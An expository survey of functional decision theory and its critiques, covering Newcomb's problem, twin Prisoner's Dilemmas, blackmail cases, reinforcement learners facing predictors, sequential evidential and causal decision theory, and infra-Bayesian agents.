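Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the question that program X could not answer: what would have followed if the agent's own procedure had returned a different option? In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes an agent's beliefs and observations and returns an option. An exact twin of the agent computes the same function, and a good predictor may have a model of the agent that computes it too. An agent following FDT supposes that the function returns each option in turn, works out what else would change, and takes the option with the best result.

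All but one of these suppositions are impossible, as they were for program X. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a general method for reasoning from them, and their critics doubt that the theory has definite verdicts without one.

### Two earlier proposals

In 2010 Yudkowsky published an earlier version of functional decision theory, called timeless decision theory (TDT). Altair explained it with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on others. CDT treats a decision as an intervention on the node for the agent's physical act, while TDT treats it as an intervention on a node for the abstract computation that produces the act. Every other instance of that computation then changes too. The modeller has to know where those instances are before drawing the network.

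The forum member Wei Dai proposed a version for programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program, S, whose input contains all its memories and observations. S also holds a list of programs that might describe the world, some of which run S. For each output it could return, S estimates how those programs would run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. This proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT).

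Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. S starts with 100 dollars, and a fair coin is flipped. On heads, S can give away the 100 dollars and gets nothing in return. On tails, it receives 10,000 dollars if a predictor foresaw that it would have given the money away on heads. If the predictor is perfect, a program that gives ends with 0 dollars after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050. A program that refuses always ends with 100. S therefore gives the money away even after seeing heads. The theory is "updateless" because S still considers the payoff from tails after it learns that the coin landed heads.

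S can do this calculation only if it has an estimate of how much the prediction depends on its output. Suppose giving raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d. Giving is then better if 0.5 × 10,000 × d is more than 0.5 × 100, so d must exceed 0.01. To estimate numbers like d, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but doesn't describe how it works. Two programmers could follow his design, write different subroutines, and produce programs that make opposite choices.

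### The formula and the diagram

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in the same notation:

CDT: the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the agent's expected utility, P its credences, x its observations and G its diagram of what depends on what. The *do* marks an intervention of the kind Sjölander uses, which sets one variable and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. In the second line, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's diagram that stands for the output of the function the agent is computing. The agent can include this node without knowing its value, just as someone can write an equation for an unknown number before solving it.

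Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares draw one arrow from the function node to the agent's act and another to the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the arrows run from the function node to both players' moves. With an exact twin and the usual payoffs, setting the node to "cooperate" yields 50 and setting it to "defect" yields 30. FDT therefore recommends cooperating here and taking one box in Newcomb's Problem, but its formula supplies only some of the steps that lead to these recommendations.

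| Step | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Include a node for the output of the decision function | The formula |
| Draw an arrow from that node to the agent's act | The modeller |
| Draw an arrow from that node to the prediction or the twin's move | The modeller |
| Decide how reliable the second arrow is, such as 99% | The story, as the modeller reads it |
| Set the node to each option and recalculate what lies downstream | The formula |
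| Take the option with the highest expected utility | The formula |

FDT's recommendations in both problems depend on the arrow from the function's output to the prediction or the twin's move. Without that arrow, changing the output would not change the prediction or the twin's move, and FDT would give the same values as CDT. In the right-hand column, p is the credence that the box is full or that the twin cooperates.

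| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 990,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Both boxes | 11,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 + 40p |
| Defect | 30 | 30 + 40p |

Probabilities alone don't show where this arrow belongs. Yudkowsky and Soares turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion problem by renaming its variables. A disposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes cancer, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. The probabilities stay the same, so followers of EDT and CDT can reuse their models and make the corresponding choices. A follower of FDT needs a new diagram, with no arrow from her decision function to cancer, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

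The arrow represents *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators working out the same sum have this relation, even on opposite sides of the universe, because both outputs depend on the same arithmetic. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares classify the link between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of it as subjunctive dependence, and the link between an agent and a lesion as mere correlation.

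They support this with an argument about precommitment. A follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box, but not to give up smoking, because quitting would do nothing for her health. The argument justifies an arrow from the agent's disposition to the prediction, which a causal theorist can also accept. But it doesn't justify an arrow between twins already in separate rooms, because under CDT, binding one of them has no benefit.

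The formulas also differ in how they handle observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the larger box only if it predicts that the chooser will take that box alone on seeing it full. Followers of EDT and CDT who see the million take it as given, so they take both boxes. For a follower of FDT, the observation only determines which node to intervene on, here the output of her function when the input is a full box. She expects 990,010 dollars if this output is "one box", since the larger box is then probably full, and 11,000 if it is "both boxes", since it is then probably empty. Both sums assume that she takes both boxes if the larger one is empty. So when she sees the million, she takes only the larger box.

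### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grew out of a report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He complains that they never explain how to revise one's credences when supposing that FDT returned a different option, and he knows of no good model for supposing impossible things.

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows. An agent who did the same would face the problem of spurious counterfactuals again. She could conclude anything from the supposition that FDT returned "both boxes", including both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain a million.

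The revised credences may not even be probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and these imply that her function returns "one box". When she supposes that it returns "both boxes", that statement gets probability 1. If she remains certain of the axioms, whatever they imply must also have probability 1, including the statement that the function does *not* return "both boxes". The probabilities of the statement and its negation then add up to 2 instead of 1.

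This also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's covers FDT as well as CDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about preference and belief. Schwarz objects that it assumes that credences remain coherent under a supposition.

He also asks what stays fixed in other problems when an agent imagines FDT choosing differently in one. Suppose that today a woman faces Neal's statistical predictor, which uses birthplace and height, and that next week she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself. In today's problem alone, taking both boxes gets her an extra 1,000 dollars. But if she imagines FDT as a theory that takes both boxes, perhaps she should also imagine that it defects against copies. She might then give up today's 1,000 dollars to keep the benefit of cooperating with her copy next week. Yudkowsky and Soares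 have no rule that prevents this.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defends the theory against some of these objections, although he favours CDT. He points out that "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm the agent would be using, just as "the president" can refer to whoever would hold the office. Tanya could have used a different algorithm, so "Tanya's algorithm returns 'cooperate'" describes a possible situation even if her actual algorithm never returns that. The supposition becomes impossible only if she is certain which function she computes and stays certain while supposing it returns something else. Kocurek thinks that people are rarely in this position, but that an AI system with access to its own code might be.

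For those cases, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by separating two meanings of "not". In the theorist's sense, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The agent may use the word in a different sense when reasoning about something impossible, so she can accept both "it returns this" and "it does not return this" without breaking the theorist's laws of probability. This makes her suppositions coherent, but she still has to decide which are reasonable. Kocurek says this depends on the context, so he regards the problem as only partly solved.

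His first proposal also leaves the twin's move open, because it doesn't settle whether Cinque would have used the same algorithm as Tanya if she had used a different one. Kocurek argues that the proposal preserves FDT's verdicts in three problems that don't involve a twin, namely Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus (where FDT recommends staying put because Death will have foreseen either choice). Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used another function, but they saw no advantage in it because she would still have to imagine every prediction of her behaviour changing to match.

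### When two machines compute the same function

Even if an agent had a method for reasoning about impossible suppositions, she would still have to know what else in the world computes her function. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is often no fact of the matter about what does.

He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that its answers have the opposite sign. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

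| Meaning of "−" in the foreign country | What the foreign calculator computes | Same function as the ordinary one? |
|---|---|---|
| The number is negative | The sum with its sign reversed | No |
| The number is positive | The sum | Yes |

MacAskill concludes that whether two processes compute the same function depends on how people interpret their symbols, and that FDT's advice therefore does too. For example, a predictor might run a simulation of the chooser that lights a red lamp whenever she would take one box. If red means "one box", the simulation computes her function, and FDT recommends taking one box. If red means "both boxes", the same simulation computes a different function, and FDT might recommend taking both.

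The reversed sign alone isn't a serious difficulty. On either interpretation, the lamp's colour depends on what the chooser's function returns, and the predictor fills the box when the lamp is red, regardless of what red is taken to mean. Dai's version already allows for a reversed sign because it includes the effects of S's output on any program logically related to S, such as one that returns only the first bit of S's output. An FDT graph could similarly include an arrow from the agent's function to anything that computes a fixed transformation of it.

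However, counting more transformations makes more of the world depend on the agent. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process computes many functions, because there are many ways to match its states to the steps of a calculation. Part of the American economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, and an agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. FDT needs a rule that excludes such accidental matches but still includes the lamp.

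Many predictors would not compute anything like the chooser's function. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, a predictor could rely on nationality. MacAskill expects FDT to treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, as it would with most ways of predicting people. Demski suggests in a comment that proponents of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

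The boundary between a predictor and a correlation is also hard to draw. Suppose a physical condition both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an assistant checks people for the condition and puts the money in the box when they have it, FDT presumably recommends taking one box, because the assistant is making a prediction. MacAskill imagines a series of assistants who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny difference between two assistants would have to reverse FDT's recommendation. He considers FDT more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory until somebody explains subjunctive dependence.

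### Whether causal decision theory has the same gap

Yudkowsky and Soares admit most of this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They describe working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

They consider the difficulty technical, since people already reason about mathematical claims that may be impossible. For example, mathematicians can discuss what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows whether that claim is false, whereas an agent who has worked out her function's output must suppose something she knows to be false.

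Yudkowsky and Soares's better reply is that CDT also depends on information that its formula doesn't supply. An agent who follows CDT needs a diagram of what causes what, and Sjölander had to rely on his own reading of Newcomb's problem to write the equations. In a deterministic world, only one act is physically possible, so the agent also has to consider acts that she can't take. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to "controlling" a function's output applies equally to controlling one's act.

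Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal theorist supposes that a two-boxer takes one box, the supposed chooser also has a decision function that returns "one box". Such a chooser could have existed, so the supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. He adds that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce don't require impossible suppositions.

The two theories also differ in how people can check their diagrams. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causal diagrams from data and experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of nothing equivalent for FDT. An experimenter can give different programs to different robots and compare the results, but can't make one program return two different outputs for the same input to see what else changes.

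### Three theories in one kind of diagram

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* puts all three theories into a common format. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli give every ordinary variable a second variable for the mechanism that produces it. For a decision D, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule R, which assigns an option to each possible observation. With U for utility, the three theories maximise

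EDT: E(U | D = d, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. CDT intervenes on the decision D, which is downstream of the rule, so the prediction doesn't change. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

The format separates two features that the original theory combined. *Updatelessness* means choosing a whole rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed. "Logical" causation means that changing a program's output changes it wherever the program runs. MacDermott and colleagues combine these features with EDT and CDT to get six theories.

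| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT without updatelessness | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box using only ordinary causation, because the agent's rule exists before the prediction and influences it. An experimenter, much like Sjölander's policy-maker, could test this influence by randomly assigning decision rules to people before the predictor examines them, then comparing its forecasts across rules. FDT's missing step therefore matters less in Newcomb's problem than FDT's critics suggest, at least when the predictor studies the agent's rule.

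For the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, MacDermott and colleagues draw two diagrams of the same pair of twins, whose policies are compiled from the same source code. In the first, the code influences both policies, but intervening on Tanya's policy doesn't change Cinque's, so she should defect. In the second, intervening on her policy changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her policy to his, and she should cooperate. Both diagrams fit the observation that the twins always make the same choice.

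An experiment wouldn't help Tanya choose between the diagrams. If the experimenter altered only her compiled policy, Cinque would behave as before. If he altered the shared code, both agents' behavior would change. Both sides expect these results but disagree about which alteration she should imagine when she deliberates. The second diagram therefore assumes FDT's answer. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this as an "epistemic problem", since nobody can say how an FDT agent could learn what she needs to know, even in principle.

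They suggest updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It conditions on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it, so it needs only correlations. It disagrees with FDT mainly in problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But an agent who already knows which rule she follows can't condition on following another, because she gives that possibility probability zero.

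Their format does show how to repair one ambiguous description. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the larger box if and only if it foresees that the chooser will take one box. A contrarian who takes one box only if the million is missing would make every prediction wrong. The remedy is to have the predictor forecast what the chooser would do *if she saw the box full*. This depends on her rule rather than her act, so the predictor can forecast a contrarian correctly.

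### Whether followers of FDT win

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results rather than from foundations. They claim that its followers get more utility than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than both in some cases of blackmail. In these cases, how agents decide affects which situations they face, so the comparison depends on which agents one averages over.

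In their blackmail case, a computer program will publish information that costs the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she correctly predicts the choice of everyone who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 9 in 10,000 of those who would refuse. FDT recommends refusing, while EDT and CDT recommend paying.

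| | Loss for those who refuse | Loss for those who pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | $900 | $1,000 |
| Average among people who are actually blackmailed | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

FDT does better in the first row. (If the blackmailer wrongly targeted more than one in 1,000 of those who refuse, FDT would recommend paying too.) Schwarz prefers a test like the second row, which compares how well people do in a given situation, however they got there. He concedes that averages like the one in the first row often favour FDT among purely selfish agents, but he would rather build an agent that follows CDT and has different desires. For example, a CDT follower proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to saving herself would also refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone.

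Anyone can also invent an environment that punishes a particular theory. For example, a mind-reader might give 1,000,000 dollars to everyone except followers of FDT. If agents met only this mind-reader and Newcomb's 99% accurate predictor, FDT's followers would earn more on average than CDT's only when more than 50.5% of encounters were with the predictor. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that such cases don't count against FDT, because no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. The cases refute the claim that FDT does best in every environment, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't make that claim.

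They claim instead that FDT appears to do best in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. The mind-reader is unfair because it pays people according to their decision theory. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair because it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

They admit that they can't define fairness exactly. In one of their examples, a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The game responds only to acts, yet an FDT agent always loses. They would like to compare this result with that of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent, but they don't know a general way to convert one game into the other.

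Schwarz finds the word "depends" just as unclear. A causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the chooser can't affect. The problem counts as fair only if the contents depend on the choice in FDT's sense. The test of whether FDT wins therefore relies on the same unexplained notion of dependence as FDT itself.

Schwarz also describes a case in which nobody sets out to punish followers of FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to him, a life with them 60, and not existing 0. Suppose also that he would have had an even chance of existing if FDT recommended not having children. Under FDT, the expected value of having children is then 60 and that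 of not having them is 50, so he has children and gets 60. A follower of CDT with the same father would get 100. The commenter replied that FDT at least makes it more likely that such a man exists. Schwarz sees no meaningful sense, even statistically, in which followers of FDT do better here.

MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are answering a different question from causal theorists. CDT is a standard for judging acts, but which theory one should want one's daughter to follow is a question about dispositions. The best disposition depends on what the world is like, and for a human brain it would probably consist of rules of thumb. He proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so that defecting can be the right act even if the right disposition is a cooperative one.

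MacAskill's most vivid counterexample involves two open boxes. If the chooser takes the left box, she sets off a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left box and burn, even though she knows exactly what will happen with either choice.

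Demski replied that one should judge her policy by the probabilities as they stood before the prediction. Someone who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb there, while someone who would take the right box almost always pays 100 dollars. By this calculation, taking the left box is better unless dying is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski added that anyone who poses a decision problem should have a definite way of putting agents into it, because this determines the probabilities.

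In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* renewed the charges that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that those it supposedly gives are implausible. It also rejected another defence, that the chooser can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, because the essay's author knows that he is conscious and can stipulate that the simulation is not. A commenter disputed this. If the stipulation is allowed, it undermines Neal's causal argument for taking one box against a simulating predictor, which assumed a conscious simulation. It doesn't affect FDT's formula, which requires only that the simulation compute the chooser's function on the same input.

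MacAskill's story doesn't specify whether the simulation gets the same input as the chooser. Another reader asked what the simulation sees. If it sees a bomb in the left box, its choice and the chooser's depend on the same output, and FDT recommends the left box. If it sees the left box empty, it runs her function on a different input. She can then follow the rule "left if it is empty, right if there is a bomb". The predictor will foresee her taking the left box and leave out the bomb. If it makes its one error in a trillion trillion and puts the bomb in, she takes the right box, pays 100 dollars and lives.

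## Repeated Newcomb problems and agents that must learn

FDT needs a diagram showing what depends on the agent's function, and nobody knows how an agent could learn such a diagram. Finnveden (2019) writes in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that CDT, EDT and FDT are each a cluster of approaches with several attempted formal versions, and that it is unclear how far these versions agree.

In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the more basic objection that one can't separate learning a model from choosing with it. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent already has a model of its problem, such as a causal diagram, and ask only how it should choose. Kosoy argued that realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and that a kind of model is meaningful only if it comes with a method for learning models of that kind. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is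 sure that the predictor is reliable, but a theory that starts from this assumption doesn't explain how the agent could have learned it.

Learning normally takes repeated trials, so Kosoy considered a repeated Newcomb problem. She claimed that any reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its choices to get more reward, will eventually take one box because that brings in the money. The program will come to treat taking one box as the cause of the money. Kosoy said that such a program looks like CDT because nothing in its model causes its own acts. Finnveden replied that learners without an explicit model of the world choose as EDT does in most or all situations. These descriptions are compatible because the program treats its acts as causes but estimates the effect of each act from the average reward in the rounds when it performed that act, and EDT uses the same averages.

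Abram Demski agreed that a theory of choice has to include learning, but he doubted that repetition could replace every part of the older theories. One example was counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor's payment after tails depends on whether the agent would have paid after heads. Kosoy didn't see how an agent could learn this from observation unless it could commit in advance. Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world. Kosoy answered that the commitments would have to expire.

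### Two predictors for the same learner

Kosoy's claim about repeated Newcomb problems depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose the visible box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and is empty otherwise. In each round, the learner takes only the opaque box with probability p.

- A *matching* predictor always foresees the act that the learner actually takes.
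- A *sampling* predictor knows p but not how the learner's random choice will turn out. It makes its own independent draw and forecasts one-boxing with probability p, as in Aaronson's rule for choosers who randomize.

Against the matching predictor, one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5. Against the sampling predictor, the averages are

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

| p | Matching: one box / both | Sampling: one box / both | Average per round, either predictor |
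|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 / 5 | 9 / 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 5.5 |

A learner earns an average of 5 + 5p per round against either predictor, so it would do best to take one box every time.

A simple learner keeps p fixed for a long block of rounds and compares the average reward of each act in that block. After each block, it moves p by 0.01 towards the better act, keeping p between 0.01 and 0.99 so that it always tries both acts. If it starts at 0.5 against the matching predictor, p rises to 0.99 and the learner earns 9.95 per round. Against the sampling predictor, two-boxing averages 5 more per round than one-boxing in every block, so the learner lowers p to 0.01 and earns only 5.05 per round. Its comparisons cannot detect that lowering p makes the box empty more often, because p is the same for both acts within each block.

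With the usual prizes of 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars, the learner would move in the same directions, but the sampling predictor would require very long blocks. At p = 0.5, it would have to try each act about two million times before the expected difference of 1,000 dollars was twice its standard error.

### What reward learners can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners whose rewards depend on both their acts and their policy, which is the set of probabilities with which they choose those acts. In their example, if a self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same way every day. If other drivers know that this type of car is always cautious, they may cut it off more often.

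The prizes of 5 and 10 come from their version of Newcomb's problem, which uses a sampling predictor. They note that one can model a predictor of acts as an ordinary learning problem. They consider the sampling predictor more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

Their main theorem concerns learners that estimate the value of each act. Suppose that such a learner keeps trying every act but increasingly favours those with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the policy does settle, it must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the learner takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable against the sampling predictor, because a learner that always took one box would get a reward of 15 instead of 10 by taking both. Two-boxing is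 the only ratifiable policy, although it has the lowest average reward.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy settles. Suppose a learner averages all its past rewards from each act, not just those in the latest block, and chooses the act with the higher average 90% of the time. While it favours one box, two-boxing pays 14 and one-boxing pays 9, so it eventually switches to favouring two-boxing. Two-boxing then pays only 6, its average falls below one-boxing's, and the learner switches back. If chance fluctuations are small, a learner that starts by favouring one box favours it in about 83% of rounds in the long run, while one that starts by favouring both boxes never switches. Saying that an agent learns from rewards is therefore not a complete specification, even when the predictor and payoffs are fixed.

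A learner that stops experimenting can also keep taking only one box. Bell and colleagues prove that its policy then only has to give equal rewards for the acts it still takes, which is always true when it takes just one act.

Ratifiable policies always exist if rewards change continuously with the policy, but some learners can't reach them. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the traveller's policy and draws a city from it. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated reward can't settle on it. Another common method, *softmax*, gives similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates and gradually shifts probability towards the act with the highest estimate. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably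 found that policy if this shift was slow enough.

Softmax fails in a three-act game that Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem. The only ratifiable policy gives each act a probability of one-third, but learners that get close to it tend to move away again. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner's policy almost surely never settles in this game. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is −10 for a loss and only 1 for a win, but they have only simulations as evidence.

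The same distinction between acts and policies applies to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If the twin draws separately from the same policy, defecting yields 20 more than cooperating whatever the policy is, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. If the twins also share their random draws, they always match, so the learner compares 50 for mutual cooperation with 30 for mutual defection and cooperates. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma learned the act with the highest expected utility. That result alone doesn't show which act a learner would choose elsewhere, because expected utility depends on how the programmer models the prediction or the other player.

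### Evidence from the next act or the whole plan

An agent that makes several choices in a row also needs a rule for what each choice is evidence about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural ways to extend EDT to such sequences but only one for CDT. They assume that a hidden state of the world may influence both the agent's acts and what it observes. The extensions use different probabilities for the next observation:

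Next-act EDT: P(observation | history, next act)

Whole-plan EDT: P(observation | history, next act, later acts that follow the plan)

CDT: P(observation | history, do(next act))

CDT gives the same result whether the agent intervenes only on its next act or also on all later acts. Intervening on a later act provides no evidence about the hidden state, so it doesn't change the probability of an earlier observation.

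Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of EDT with a sequential version of the story in which a parasite causes a fondness for cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can first see a doctor, who cures any infection. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls sick immediately. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20%. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, petting the kitten 1 and falling sick −10.

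Next-act EDT values skipping the doctor as follows, given that the agent won't pet a kitten if it meets one:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) = −4.3

The 0.4 is the chance of falling sick immediately, and 1/21 is the chance that an agent who meets a kitten and doesn't pet it is infected. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so next-act EDT recommends it. Whole-plan EDT already counts the plan not to pet a kitten as evidence of health, so it values skipping the visit at −3.5 and recommends skipping it. CDT recommends seeing the doctor, because skipping the visit and petting any kitten is worth −4.4.

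However, the figure of −3.5 depends on a detail missing from the story. The model requires a "yes" or "no" at both steps, even if the agent is already sick and has no kitten to pet. Everitt and colleagues give each idle answer a probability of one half. Under the plan, the agent answers "no", so conditioning on the plan discards half of the cases in which the agent falls sick immediately. This lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 35%. Without the idle answer, the probability would be 51%, and skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1. Both kinds of EDT would then recommend seeing the doctor.

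The extensions also agree in some sequential versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, both kinds of EDT recommend not looking. Both value not looking and then taking one box at 990,000 dollars. An agent that looked would then take both boxes, which next-act EDT values at 501,000 dollars and whole-plan EDT at only 11,000, because whole-plan EDT counts the plan to take both as evidence that the box is empty. A CDT agent is indifferent about looking, but before the prediction it would pay 300,000 dollars for a contract that fined it 2,000 dollars for taking both boxes. With the contract, it would take one box and end up with 700,000 dollars, compared with an expected 501,000 without it.

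CDT has a different problem with learning. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can give the same probabilities for every sequence of acts and observations but divide the uncertainty differently between the hidden state and later chance events. EDT recommends the same acts in both models, while CDT may recommend different ones. A record of acts and observations can't show which model is right, so an agent that follows CDT needs another source of causal information. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

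### Models that leave something out

Kosoy proposed letting agents learn *incomplete* models, which describe some features of the world and leave others open. Such a model is equivalent to the set of all complete descriptions that fit it. The agent values a policy by its worst result across that set.

She applied this to *XOR blackmail*, a problem in which EDT does badly. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner 1,000,000 dollars. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner asks for 1,000 dollars in a letter. The letter claims that exactly one of these statements is true:

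- There are no termites, and you will pay.
- There are termites, and you will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect the termites, so owners who pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who refuse lose $10,000.

Both of the following incomplete models fit what an owner would observe over many rounds.

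| Model | What it leaves open | Best guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Termites come 1% of the time, whatever happens | Whether a letter arrives | −$10,000, by refusing |
| If you pay, there are no termites | Whether a letter arrives, so whether you can pay | −$1,000,000 |

Kosoy argued that an agent that can learn the model in the top row will do at least as well as that model's guarantee, which requires refusing to pay. The other model doesn't change this, because its guarantee is so poor.

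Kosoy and others later developed this idea into *infra-Bayesianism*. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of these probabilities unspecified and prepare for the worst case. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models the repeated problem by including in the state of the world the policy that a perfect predictor has foreseen. If the agent's act deviates from that policy, the model treats the case as a contradiction and removes it from the calculation. An agent therefore can't take both boxes when the opaque one is full, so one-boxing yields 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing yields 1,000. A learner must converge to one-boxing if it has this model among its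 hypotheses and its average loss approaches the lowest possible. The rewards are the same as with the matching predictor, so the simple learner would also converge to one-boxing. The method makes more difference in XOR blackmail, where it recommends refusing to pay, and in counterfactual mugging, where it recommends paying.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on problems where it makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. The agent stores a finite list of ways to evaluate outcomes and picks the policy whose lowest value across that list is highest. It updates the list after each observation.

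In their Newcomb test, the visible box held 1 and the opaque box held 10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy and had an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. At an accuracy of 0.8, always taking one box earns an average of 8 and always taking both earns an average of 3. At 0.55, the two policies earn the same. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

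This result doesn't answer Kosoy's objection, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned" in this test. They also left nothing unspecified, so preparing for the worst case doesn't explain the result. At perfect accuracy, their predictor works like the sampling predictor, against which the simple learner ended up taking both boxes. Their agent did better because it compared whole policies and knew how each would affect the prediction.

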